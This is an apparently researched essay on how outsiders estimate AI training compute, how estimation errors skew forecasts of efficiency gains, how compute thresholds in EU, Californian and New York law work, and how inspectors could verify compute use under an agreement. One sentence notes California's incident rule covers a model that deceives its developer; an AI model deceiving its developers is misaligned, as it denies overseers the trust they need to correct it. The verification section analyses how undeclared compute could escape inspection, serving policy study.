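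Later evidence counts against Kessler's figure. The research firm IDC found that Huawei had shipped more than 300,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2025 alone, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). IDC may count some chips that the other estimates leave out. Kessler may also have counted only chips that Chinese factories could make from scratch, which would exclude those built around TSMC's dies.

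A low estimate of Huawei's output is less reassuring than it looks, because Huawei still has the parts it didn't use. If it had made 200,000 910Cs instead of 610,000, the same calculation would leave enough memory for 690,000 more in 2026.

The calculation also assumes that Huawei keeps building chips the same way. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out around the end of 2025, keeping Huawei below a million chips in 2026 unless it obtained more memory. IDC counted 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million for the full year, half of them a new model that uses slower, more widely available memory. New memory supplies are hard to track too. Huawei now designs its own high-bandwidth memory but doesn't say who makes it, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

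### Spare, leased and shifting capacity

A company can also increase its computation by getting more work from the chips it already has. Benchmark.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja marnuje miliardy. Wąskie gardła hamują rozwój*, citing The Information, reports that in 2026 xAI was using about 11 per cent of the capacity of its 500,000 to 550,000 chips, compared with 40 to 46 per cent at Meta and Google. An outsider who assumed 40 per cent for xAI would have overestimated its useful work by a factor of 3.6. If xAI later reached 44 per cent, it would quadruple its output with the same chips. The article also reports that some researchers inflate their usage figures to avoid losing chips to other teams, so even a company's internal records may overstate useful work.

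Leasing moves capacity from one company to another without a sale:

capacity available = installed chips owned + capacity leased in − capacity leased out

Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. About 280,000 of those were at Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents, leaving about 1.1 million for SpaceX's own AI division. A lease to Google that began in October reduces that by roughly another 280,000, though SpaceX is also adding chips. Adding Anthropic's capacity to SpaceX's owned total counts Colossus 1 twice.

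Companies can also move chips between serving customers and training. According to Sun's *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model*, Lau said in November 2025 that Tencent puts its own needs ahead of renting out chips when supply is short, and that its cloud revenue would otherwise be growing faster. An outsider who estimated Tencent's computing capacity from its cloud revenue would therefore get too low a figure.

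Moving a small share of a company's chips from serving customers to training can free up a lot of compute relative to a single training run. Suppose Anthropic used 40 per cent of its 1.19 million H100-equivalents to serve customers, in line with its 2025 spending. Moving a tenth of those chips to training for 90 days would provide about 1.5×10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. The move would not change the company's chip purchases, installed fleet or leases.

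### Which observations narrow the error

Evidence of installation helps most while a fleet is growing quickly. The 240,000 H100s that the imaginary buyer had installed after a year would need about 350 megawatts. If the outsider could estimate that power to within a factor of 1.4 from satellite images of cooling equipment, they would put the number of chips between 170,000 and 340,000. Even that wide range would make it unlikely that all 400,000 purchased chips were running. Images from the following quarters would also show the fleet still growing after purchases had stopped.

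Cooling equipment shows only how much hardware a site could run, so metered electricity is a useful second check. A site that draws 200 megawatts can't be running 350 megawatts of chips at full load, even if it has enough cooling for them. Cooling and electricity data together distinguish chips in operation from chips in storage much better than sales data can.

Periodic chip counts stop old errors from carrying forward. If a company buys 400,000 chips in a year and an outsider overestimates each quarter's purchases by 10 per cent, the estimated stock will be 40,000 chips too high by the end of the year, and the error will remain until those chips retire. A count accurate to 2 per cent would reduce the error to 8,000. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors count the chips in data centres and install cameras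 to make sure they stay there. Outsiders don't have the access needed for such counts.

Once the buyer's backlog has cleared, utilisation becomes the larger source of error. At the end of the first year, counting every purchased chip as running overstates the running fleet by a factor of 1.67, while assuming 40 per cent utilisation when the true figure is 30 overstates the work done by a factor of 1.33. By the seventh quarter, only the utilisation error remains. Counting chips more carefully would not reduce it or show how much of the work was training. An observer would need records of what the chips ran and a way to check them, which compute accounting is meant to provide.

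## What do these errors do to AI forecasts?

Forecasters need to know how fast training compute is growing, how much a given increase improves a model's abilities, and how much progress came from better methods instead. If every compute estimate is four times too high, the estimated growth rate is still correct, but it will be too high if outsiders overestimate recent models' compute by a larger factor than older models'.

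### Splitting progress between compute and efficiency

In Epoch AI's data, the training compute of frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. Forecasters combine the two trends in a quantity called effective compute, which an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter defines as:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

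With an efficiency gain of 4, a training run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 4×10^25 FLOP, the amount older methods would have needed to produce an equally capable model. An outsider who knows the growth factor for effective compute can divide it by the growth factor for training compute to estimate the growth in efficiency. If the estimate of training compute growth is too high, the estimate of efficiency growth will be too low by the same factor.

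Suppose compute appears to have grown fivefold a year for two years while efficiency grew sixfold, but the latest model turns out to have used a quarter of the assumed compute.

| | As first estimated | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth over two years | 25-fold | 6.25-fold |
| Compute growth per year | 5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total progress per year | 30-fold | 30-fold |
| Efficiency growth per year | 6-fold | 12-fold |
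| Efficiency's share of progress, on a log scale | 53 per cent | 73 per cent |

If the outsider had overestimated only the earlier model's compute, the error would have had the opposite effect. Compute would really have grown tenfold a year and efficiency threefold.

Both systematic and random errors distort growth rates more over short periods. Spread over six years instead of two, the same fourfold error would reduce fivefold annual growth only to about fourfold. If a forecaster compares just two models released two years apart, and each estimate has an independent random error of a factor of 3, estimated annual growth of fivefold could correspond to actual growth of anything from 2.3-fold to 11-fold.

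Kaplan's claim that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains fits the corrected column. Kaplan could draw on Anthropic's own records, but outsiders can attempt only a rough check. Amodei's remark about cost implies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, used 1.4 to 3.6×10^25 FLOP. A 2026 model just under Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would have used 2.8 to 7.1 times as much. Over about two years, that is growth of 1.7 to 2.7 times a year, well below fivefold a year. But the starting figure comes from a vague remark, and Anthropic's largest models may be above the ceiling.

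### How fast efficiency is improving

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. They wanted a measure of ability that would last longer than any one test. A test on which two models both score zero cannot show which is better, and most tests become too easy within a few years. So they gave every model a capability and every test a difficulty, and fitted both to the published scores:

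expected score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the slope describes how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Two models that took different tests can still be compared through other models that took both tests.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes no assumption about how ability depends on training compute, so errors in compute estimates can't distort its capability scale. But the researchers need a compute figure for each model when they use the scale to estimate efficiency, so the errors affect that estimate. Their efficiency estimate is higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

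That is not a demanding standard, since the estimates in the Epoch AI essay range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The essay attributes this mainly to a shortage of data, including missing compute figures. Its author's best guess, covering both pre-training and later training, is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Parker Whitfill has also objected to the common simplifying assumption in this work that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. The author says correcting it might make one of the published growth rates up to nine times lower.

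The choice of models can matter as much as their compute figures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with independent test scores. For each level of ability, it tracks the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. It finds that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, compared with about threefold in a study of 2012 to 2023. A reader on LessWrong objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for poor efficiency with a lot of compute. Later models look efficient by comparison, and overestimating an early model's compute has the same effect. If the estimate is four times too high and the comparison covers one year, a true fourfold gain appears to be 16-fold.

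Efficiency gains also vary with the size of the run. In experiments cited by the Epoch AI essay, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3×10^16. Patel and Han suggest that careful data filtering, by contrast, helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. An efficiency figure measured at one scale may therefore be wrong at another, even if every compute figure behind it is exact.

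### What ten times more compute buys

Many forecasts also need an estimate of how ability rises with compute. The LessWrong post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* plots Epoch AI's compute estimates against METR's measure of task length, which is the time a person would need for tasks that AI agents complete half the time. Across all the models, ten times more compute goes with tasks about five times as long. For the four OpenAI GPT models alone, the figure is 3.2. For AI agents to complete tasks ten times as long, a developer would need 28 times more compute on the first estimate and 92 times more on the second.

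Neither figure isolates the effect of compute, as the post acknowledges, because newer models also had better methods. Errors that grow over time further distort the relation between compute and task length. Suppose estimated compute rises from 10^24 to 4×10^26 FLOP across the data, but the true endpoint is 10^26. Correcting the endpoint raises the growth in task length from fivefold to eightfold for every tenfold increase in compute.

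Compute estimates inferred from test scores can't be used to study how scores depend on compute, because the reasoning would be circular. Suppose older models needed 4×10^25 FLOP to reach a certain score, and a new one reaches it with 10^25 because of better methods. The score-based estimate for the new model will still be 4×10^25. That puts the model on the trend line for older models, which hides the fourfold gain in efficiency and makes the trend look better supported than it is. With enough such models in the data, efficiency would seem to have stopped improving.

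Epoch AI advises leaving such estimates out. This avoids the circularity but removes a lot of data, and the missing models are not a random sample. The LessWrong post had no compute figures for o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the Claude 4 models, which were among the strongest of their time. If secretive developers are also unusually efficient, as Anthropic believes it is, the remaining sample will understate progress in efficiency.

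A milder version of the problem is harder to remove. An estimator choosing between 60 and 120 training tokens per parameter may pick the higher number because the model seems very capable. The estimate would still be classed as a count of operations, but it would depend partly on the model's ability. One reader of the post went further and asked o3 to guess the effective compute of each OpenAI model, while admitting that this "doesn't really make sense".

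### OpenAI's falling loss

Forecasters can use pre-training loss to follow progress without knowing compute. At METR, Cotra and Denain found the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss by fitting two straight lines to the figures for its models, with the lines meeting in February 2026. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, so the steep line covers less than a year of releases. They also discuss what more data would help to interpret the acceleration.

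OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation, but does not say how much came from larger runs and how much from better methods. Converting the loss into effective compute wouldn't settle the matter either, because the conversion depends on a quantity that OpenAI says it does not know. Loss usually follows a curve of this form:

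loss = floor + a × compute^(−b)

The floor is the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict. If b is 0.1 and methods stay the same, lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 takes 14 times as much compute with a floor of 0.3, and 74 times as much with a floor of 0.5.

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks METR should have considered a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale pre-training for two years, and its co-founder Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used its existing computing capacity for several larger runs. That would produce a burst of progress followed by a return to slower progress.

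OpenAI expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and the model that began producing its major mathematical results was at about 0.76. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the recent rate and 2.7 years at the earlier rate. Knowing the compute of each model would help a forecaster choose between the two rates, because a company can't repeat progress that came from using up spare capacity.

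Mowshowitz also notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected the data for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. That could distort the early part of the curve, but the change came too soon to explain a bend in 2026.

Loss and ability can improve at different rates. According to IT之家, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss and scored only 137. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration in test scores to April 2024, almost two years before the bend in OpenAI's loss. Reinforcement learning probably explains the gap. According to a comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, it too may bring only a one-time gain as its compute catches up with that of pre-training, which would move the long-run trend forward by less than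 a year.

### Constant and growing errors

The table compares the effect of overestimating every run fourfold (middle column) with that of overestimating only the latest run fourfold, at the end of two years of data (last column). The third row starts from a run estimated at 4×10^26 FLOP.

| Forecast, with its original value | All estimates too high | Only the latest too high |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth per year: 5-fold | No change | 2.5-fold |
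| Efficiency growth per year: 6-fold | No change | 12-fold |
| Time until a run reaches 10^28 FLOP: 2.0 years | 2.9 years | 5.0 years |
| Ability on a given date, extrapolated from scores | No change | No change |

If every compute estimate is wrong by the same factor, the estimated growth rate is still correct because the error cancels out. But the error does change the forecast date for reaching a fixed amount of compute and the count of models above a legal threshold. It also affects comparisons between estimated compute and a physical limit. According to the LessWrong post, 500,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips running for a year could perform at most about 10^31 FLOP, enough for tasks of around 2.5 months. If all the compute estimates behind the post's trend were four times too high, the same chips would be enough for tasks of about 6.5 months.

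Forecasts that extrapolate test scores over time don't rely on compute, but they have other problems, including the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures but not on the fourth, which is based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

They are also of little use for predicting what would happen if compute grew more slowly. The reader who consulted o3 estimated that an AI able to do month-long tasks would need about 3.5 factors of ten more effective compute than o3, which would take 3.5 years at tenfold growth a year. That date is the same whether compute grows fivefold and efficiency twofold each year, or compute 2.5-fold and efficiency fourfold. If compute stopped growing, however, reaching such an AI would take 11.6 years if efficiency doubled each year and 5.8 years if it quadrupled.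 An outsider who had overestimated the compute used in recent runs would attribute too much progress to compute, and so expect a limit on compute to delay progress far more than it would.

Both numbers assume that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate, which is doubtful if the limit also covered the chips used for experiments. However, according to IT之家, McCandlish expects that progress may speed up without much larger runs as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

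Whether such research could feed on itself is the question behind forecasts of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common test:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

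In the simplest models, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below. r is calculated from logarithmic growth rates, so raising efficiency growth from sixfold to twelvefold raises r by 39 per cent. An estimate of 0.8 would become 1.1, so one wrong compute figure would reverse the forecast.

A developer can avoid that mistake because it knows its own compute. In Davidson's made-up example, a company trains a model with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026 and calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of about threefold. An outsider who estimated the 2026 run at 1.2×10^26 would conclude that the company's methods had become slightly worse. Davidson warns that even the company's figure is too high for predicting an intelligence explosion, since some of the gain appears only because the 2026 run was larger. Testing the new methods at the 2025 scale would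 remove that effect, but in the example this lowers the gain only to 2.5-fold.

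## What do laws with compute thresholds measure?

Three laws place extra safety duties on developers of AI models whose training compute exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The European and Californian laws already apply, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three rely on the developer's own count, and the European rules are much more specific about what to include.

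### What developers have to count

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable available and therefore poses "systemic risk". The model's provider has to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to add up the FLOP. The guidelines don't bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

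California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same definition.

| Use of compute | European Union | California and New York |
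|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Exempt | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Exempt | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | Exempt | Not mentioned |
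| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Exempt | Not mentioned |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | Exempt | Not mentioned |

Suppose a company uses 6×10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model, 10^24 for reinforcement learning, and 4×10^24 to generate private training text with a teacher model. Under the European rules, the total is 1.1×10^25 FLOP, just above the 10^25 threshold. If the company published the text, the total would fall to 7×10^24. The teacher's own training wouldn't count in either case, though it took 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

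These rules could affect whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro crosses the European threshold. Its published size and token count imply 9.7×10^24 FLOP of pre-training, about 3 per cent below the threshold. Compute used for attention, for generating private synthetic data and for the final stage, in which the model learns to imitate specialised expert models, would also count. Training the experts arguably would not, because they act as teachers. The model is probably above the threshold, but an outsider can't be certain even with its exact size and token count.

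### Estimating and notifying in Europe

Providers may count operations, multiply chips by time, or use any other method, as long as they judge the result accurate within 30 per cent. They report it to two significant figures, although with that margin a reported 2.3×10^25 could mean anything from 1.6 to 3.0×10^25. The duty to notify the Commission also depends on the estimate, so a provider that calculates 8×10^24 doesn't have to notify, even though the true total could be 1.04×10^25 within the permitted error.

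The assumed utilisation can decide whether a model reaches a threshold, as one of the European Commission's examples shows. The Commission estimates that an image model trained for 200,000 hours on A100 chips at 50 per cent utilisation took about 10^23 FLOP, its rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose. At 40 per cent, the total would be 8.6×10^22, below the minimum. An outsider would have to guess the utilisation, which the provider can look up.

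The Commission also offers a shortcut, 6 × parameters × tokens, but only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Applying it to all 235 billion parameters of Alibaba's Qwen3 flagship gives 5.1×10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. Counting only the 22 billion parameters the model uses for each token gives 4.8×10^24 FLOP, about half the threshold.

Because developers plan large runs well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, they have to keep tracking compute for the rest of the model's life, including after release.

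A provider whose model is above the threshold can use actual or forecast test results to argue that the model is not among the most capable. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't get an exemption by pointing to safeguards it has added.

### What regulators can check

The Commission starts from the provider's figure and a description of how the provider reached it. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Demanding information is the most useful of these powers for checking compute, because an evaluation shows what a model can do but gives little indication of how many FLOP were used to train it.

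A provider that fails to notify can also face a fine, but someone first has to suspect that its model exceeds the threshold, and outside estimates can help with that. The Commission doesn't always need to prove how much compute was used, since it can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies this option as a difference between the European law and American bills.

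California's law has no such option, so its coverage depends entirely on the 10^26 figure. Developers don't have to tell the state when a model passes it. When they release a frontier model, they must publish a report covering matters such as languages and intended uses, but they don't have to state compute. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Only the Attorney General can seek the law's civil penalties, which apply to those larger companies and are capped at $1 million per violation.

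The law sets out no procedure for auditing compute. Its whistleblower protections cover employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents, but these employees may not know how long the chips ran. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that other staff have some protection because existing California law covers people who report lawbreaking.

New York may learn more about training compute under its RAISE Act. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers will have to file a statement every two years with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement must include the company's owners and contacts and anything else the office requires, which could include training compute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements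 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. Penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both state laws could change soon. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model, considering, among other things, whether outsiders could verify who is covered. Congress could also override the states. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing the California and New York rules and an Illinois bill into federal law and then pre-empting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes three competing federal texts, including one from Anthropic that would override some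 state laws.

### The chance of misclassifying a model

Suppose an outsider estimates that a model took 6×10^25 FLOP, and that the error is log-normal, meaning that the true value is equally likely to be twice the estimate or half of it. If the 90 per cent interval extends a factor F either way, then:

chance of exceeding the threshold = 1 − Φ(1.645 × ln(threshold ÷ estimate) ÷ ln F)

Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. With F = 3 and a threshold of 10^26, the value in brackets is 0.76, which gives a chance of 22 per cent.

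| 90 per cent interval | Chance of exceeding 10^26 | Chance of exceeding 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 22 per cent | 99.6 per cent |
| Factor of 10 | 36 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Factor of 31 | 40 per cent | 80 per cent |

The same estimate is therefore good evidence that the European law covers the model, but poor evidence about whether the Californian law does. If an outsider listed 20 such models as below 10^26, each with an interval of a factor of 10, about seven would be above it.

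These chances assume that the estimates are unbiased. The errors in estimates for Claude models make it plausible that the outsider's method typically gives figures double the true value. If so, the chance that the true figure exceeds 10^26 falls to 4 per cent for an uncertainty of a factor of 3, and to 19 per cent for a factor of 10.

How much certainty a regulator needs depends on what it plans to do. A 22 per cent chance is a good reason to ask a company for its figure, but far too low to justify a fine. The Commission can request the figure, but California's law gives officials no comparable way to obtain it.

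Outsiders have already disagreed about which models pass 10^26. An article by Ethan Mollick apparently placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet too high, and Anthropic corrected it in a message that Willison quoted. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* errs in the other direction. It claims that no current model meets the threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above the current generation. By then Epoch AI had already listed Grok-3 as above 10^26, and the threshold is only 2.6 times Meta's own figure for Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024.

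### How many models are above each line

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's estimates to count about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. They forecast future totals by projecting how much compute developers would use for training and dividing it among large and small models in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023.

| End of year | Above 10^25 (90 per cent interval) | Above 10^26 (90 per cent interval) |
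|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

They tested the method by "predicting" the counts for 2020 to 2023, after fitting it to data that included those years. Every true count fell inside the interval, but this is weaker support than a test on data the method had not been fitted to.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. The agreement adds little evidence that either forecast is accurate, since both extrapolate from the same database.

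Nobody can yet score either forecast, because most developers still don't publish their training compute totals. Kumar and Manning's medians for 2025 and 2026 can both be right only if 17 models passed 10^26 in 2026. Anthropic, one of the most prolific frontier developers, says most of its releases that year were below that threshold. Kumar and Manning also assumed that the share of AI compute used to train released models would not fall before 2027. If companies have moved chips to experiments and to serving customers, the true count is probably in the lower half of the forecast interval. The forecast for 10^25 is less affected, since a model well below 10^26 can still be above 10^25.

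The count also depends on how one model is defined. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 on V3. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as one model. California requires a developer to publish a new report for each substantially modified version of a frontier model, so there could be many more reports than training runs.

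Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier. If it included every new model within a factor of 10 of the largest run so far, it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But regulators would have to know the size of the largest run, which is often among the least certain figures. Nesov's estimates for the top models of 2026 range from 3×10^26 to 1.3×10^27 FLOP, which would put the threshold between 3×10^25 and 1.3×10^26 FLOP.

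### Whether compute is worth measuring

A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Training costs also rise with compute. At $2 per H100-hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million, so either threshold exempts most universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler add that cloud providers could verify how much compute a customer uses without learning the details of the customer's methods. They also argue that evading a threshold is largely self-defeating, because a developer that cuts compute to stay below it will usually get a weaker and less dangerous model.

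That last argument is somewhat weaker than it was. Epoch AI argues, in an article written with Google DeepMind policy staff, that some FLOP improve a model far more than others. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. The extra training took relatively little compute, and using the same amount for more pre-training would have changed the score very little. All three laws count this later training, but they give each FLOP the same weight. A company could therefore make a model much more capable while keeping it under the threshold.

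Epoch AI also objects that companies improve models through work that the count leaves out, such as training teacher models and reward models. The European rules partly address this by counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data. They exempt the compute used to train teachers, which is reasonable when the teacher is on the European market and subject to the same duties. But if the company keeps the teacher private, student models can inherit much of its ability without the teacher's training compute appearing in any released model's total. Counting that compute in full would create a different problem, because it could put a small and fairly weak student above the threshold.

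Epoch AI also points out that a finished model can do more when it has tools, such as web search or a place to run code, and more time to work on each answer. Training compute doesn't measure these gains. Regulators can respond by using compute only to decide which models to examine, and then testing each one with its tools. Heim and Koessler recommend this kind of initial filter, and Epoch AI accepts that compute has advantages here because auditors can check it afterwards and compare it across companies.

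The two sides disagree more about how long the filter will keep working. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, so regulators could adjust the threshold as methods improved. Epoch AI thinks adjustments alone will probably not be enough, because training now combines several kinds of compute whose effects nobody understands well. The growth of reinforcement learning since 2024 supports Epoch AI's view. But regulators still lack a better early filter, because measures that track risk more closely, such as tests of ability, mostly become available only after training.

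### Lowering the line to 10^25

Anthropic (2026) proposed different criteria in its June *Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Auditors can check revenue and spending much more easily than FLOP, and the lower compute threshold would leave less doubt about the largest models, since a model estimated at 6×10^25 FLOP would almost certainly exceed it. Models near the new threshold, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would still be in doubt, but the revenue and spending tests would exclude those from smaller companies.

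McCandlish defended the proposal in December, according to ITHome (IT之家), arguing that a threshold of 10^26 operations alone would miss some capable models. Under SB 53, for example, a company that has trained a model above 10^26 is a frontier developer, but it must publish a report on release only for models that are themselves above 10^26. A Claude model below that threshold would therefore not need a report, however capable it was.

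McCandlish also said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10^26 threshold. A lower threshold might not have changed that, because California requires developers to report an incident only if it involves death, injury, catastrophic damage or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading labs had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

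The main drawback of a lower threshold is that regulators would have more models to oversee. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates for the end of 2026, lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would more than triple the number of models, from 24 to 77, though the financial tests would exclude some. The benefit may also be short-lived. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers will be able to match the abilities of a 10^26 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on ability.

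## How would inspectors verify compute use under an agreement?

The European, Californian and New York laws start from a developer's own count of its compute. Governments that agreed to limit AI development would not want to rely on a rival's count, so researchers have proposed compute accounting. Inspectors would work out how much computation a registered set of chips could have done in a given period, subtract the work they had verified, and check whether the remainder was large enough for a violation. They would not have to estimate individual models' training compute, and the accounts would cover experiments and serving customers as well as final training runs.

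*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into four checks: that the declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that the registered chips did no other large job, and that no large group of chips is missing from the register. A violator would exploit the weakest check, so a system is only about as good as that one. Compute accounting mainly helps with the third check, but it depends on the first, because a false declaration can make a chip look busy when it was free for other work.

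### The accounts, step by step

1. Register the chips. Owners declare what they have and where it is. Inspectors then follow random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction.
2. Establish total capacity. This is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period, which inspectors can convert to FLOP.
3. Collect the declared workloads. Operators declare what the chips did and supply the code, data, model weights and some intermediate results.
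4. Re-run samples. Inspectors repeat random pieces of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results.
5. Add up the verified use. Only work that passes the checks counts.
6. Bound the remainder. Inspectors convert the unexplained chip-hours to FLOP and compare the result with the agreement's limit.

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and inspectors examine 30 days of work.

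| Use | Chip-hours (million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 72.0 | 100 per cent |
| Training, declared and verified | 43.2 | 60 per cent |
| Service to customers, declared and verified | 25.2 | 35 per cent |
| Unexplained | 3.6 | 5 per cent |

At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the whole site could do about 10^26 FLOP in that time. The unexplained 5 per cent could amount to about 5×10^24 FLOP, or half the European Union's threshold.

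A 5 per cent gap that sounds tolerable for one month can add up, because a developer can pause a training run and continue it later. If the same gap recurs every month, it will reach 10^25 FLOP in two months and 6×10^25 in a year. To keep the yearly total below 10^25, inspectors would have to explain 99.2 per cent of the site's capacity. The gap is equivalent to 5,000 chips running full time. Baker and colleagues want their system to detect any use equivalent to thousands of advanced chips running for several months, so a steady 5 per cent gap at a site this large could hide use of that size.

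The register is another source of error. If 1 per cent of the chips are missing from it, the site can do another 10^24 FLOP a month uncounted.

Broken chips and poor record-keeping also produce gaps, so a gap does not prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate particular workloads, and then demand closer monitoring or a temporary pause of the cluster.

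### Re-running a sample

Inspectors can check a lot of declared work by repeating a little of it. Suppose an operator divides its month of declared work into 10,000 segments, of which 5 per cent are false. If a re-run always exposes a false segment, the chance that 59 random checks find at least one is:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95 per cent

Those 59 segments make up 0.6 per cent of the declared work, so about 560 H100s could re-run them in a month. If only 1 per cent of the segments are false, inspectors need 299 checks for the same confidence, and about 2,800 H100s to run them in the same time.

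A re-run does not always expose a false segment, though. Large computations rarely give exactly the same result twice, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors therefore have to accept approximate matches, which leaves some room for fabricated results. Baker and colleagues describe extra tests for fabrication but list the problem as unsolved.

Inspectors also need suitable hardware. If they use the same make of chip as the operator, a flaw deliberately built into the design could affect both results. They could ask the operator to convert its code for another make of chip, but this takes work and the two versions may not match closely. They could also simulate the operator's chip in software, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this would cost about 10,000 times as much as using the real chip, so it is practical only for tiny samples.

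### Why the true bound is wider

The 5×10^24 figure assumes that the declared work needed all the chip-hours the operator assigned to it. If the same work could have run faster, some of those hours were available for something else. The table changes one assumption at a time. It assumes that chips serving customers run at 10 per cent utilisation, because generating text uses them inefficiently.

| What inspectors have wrong | Unexplained chip-hours (million) | Utilisation of the undeclared work | Room for undeclared work (FLOP) |
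|---|---|---|---|
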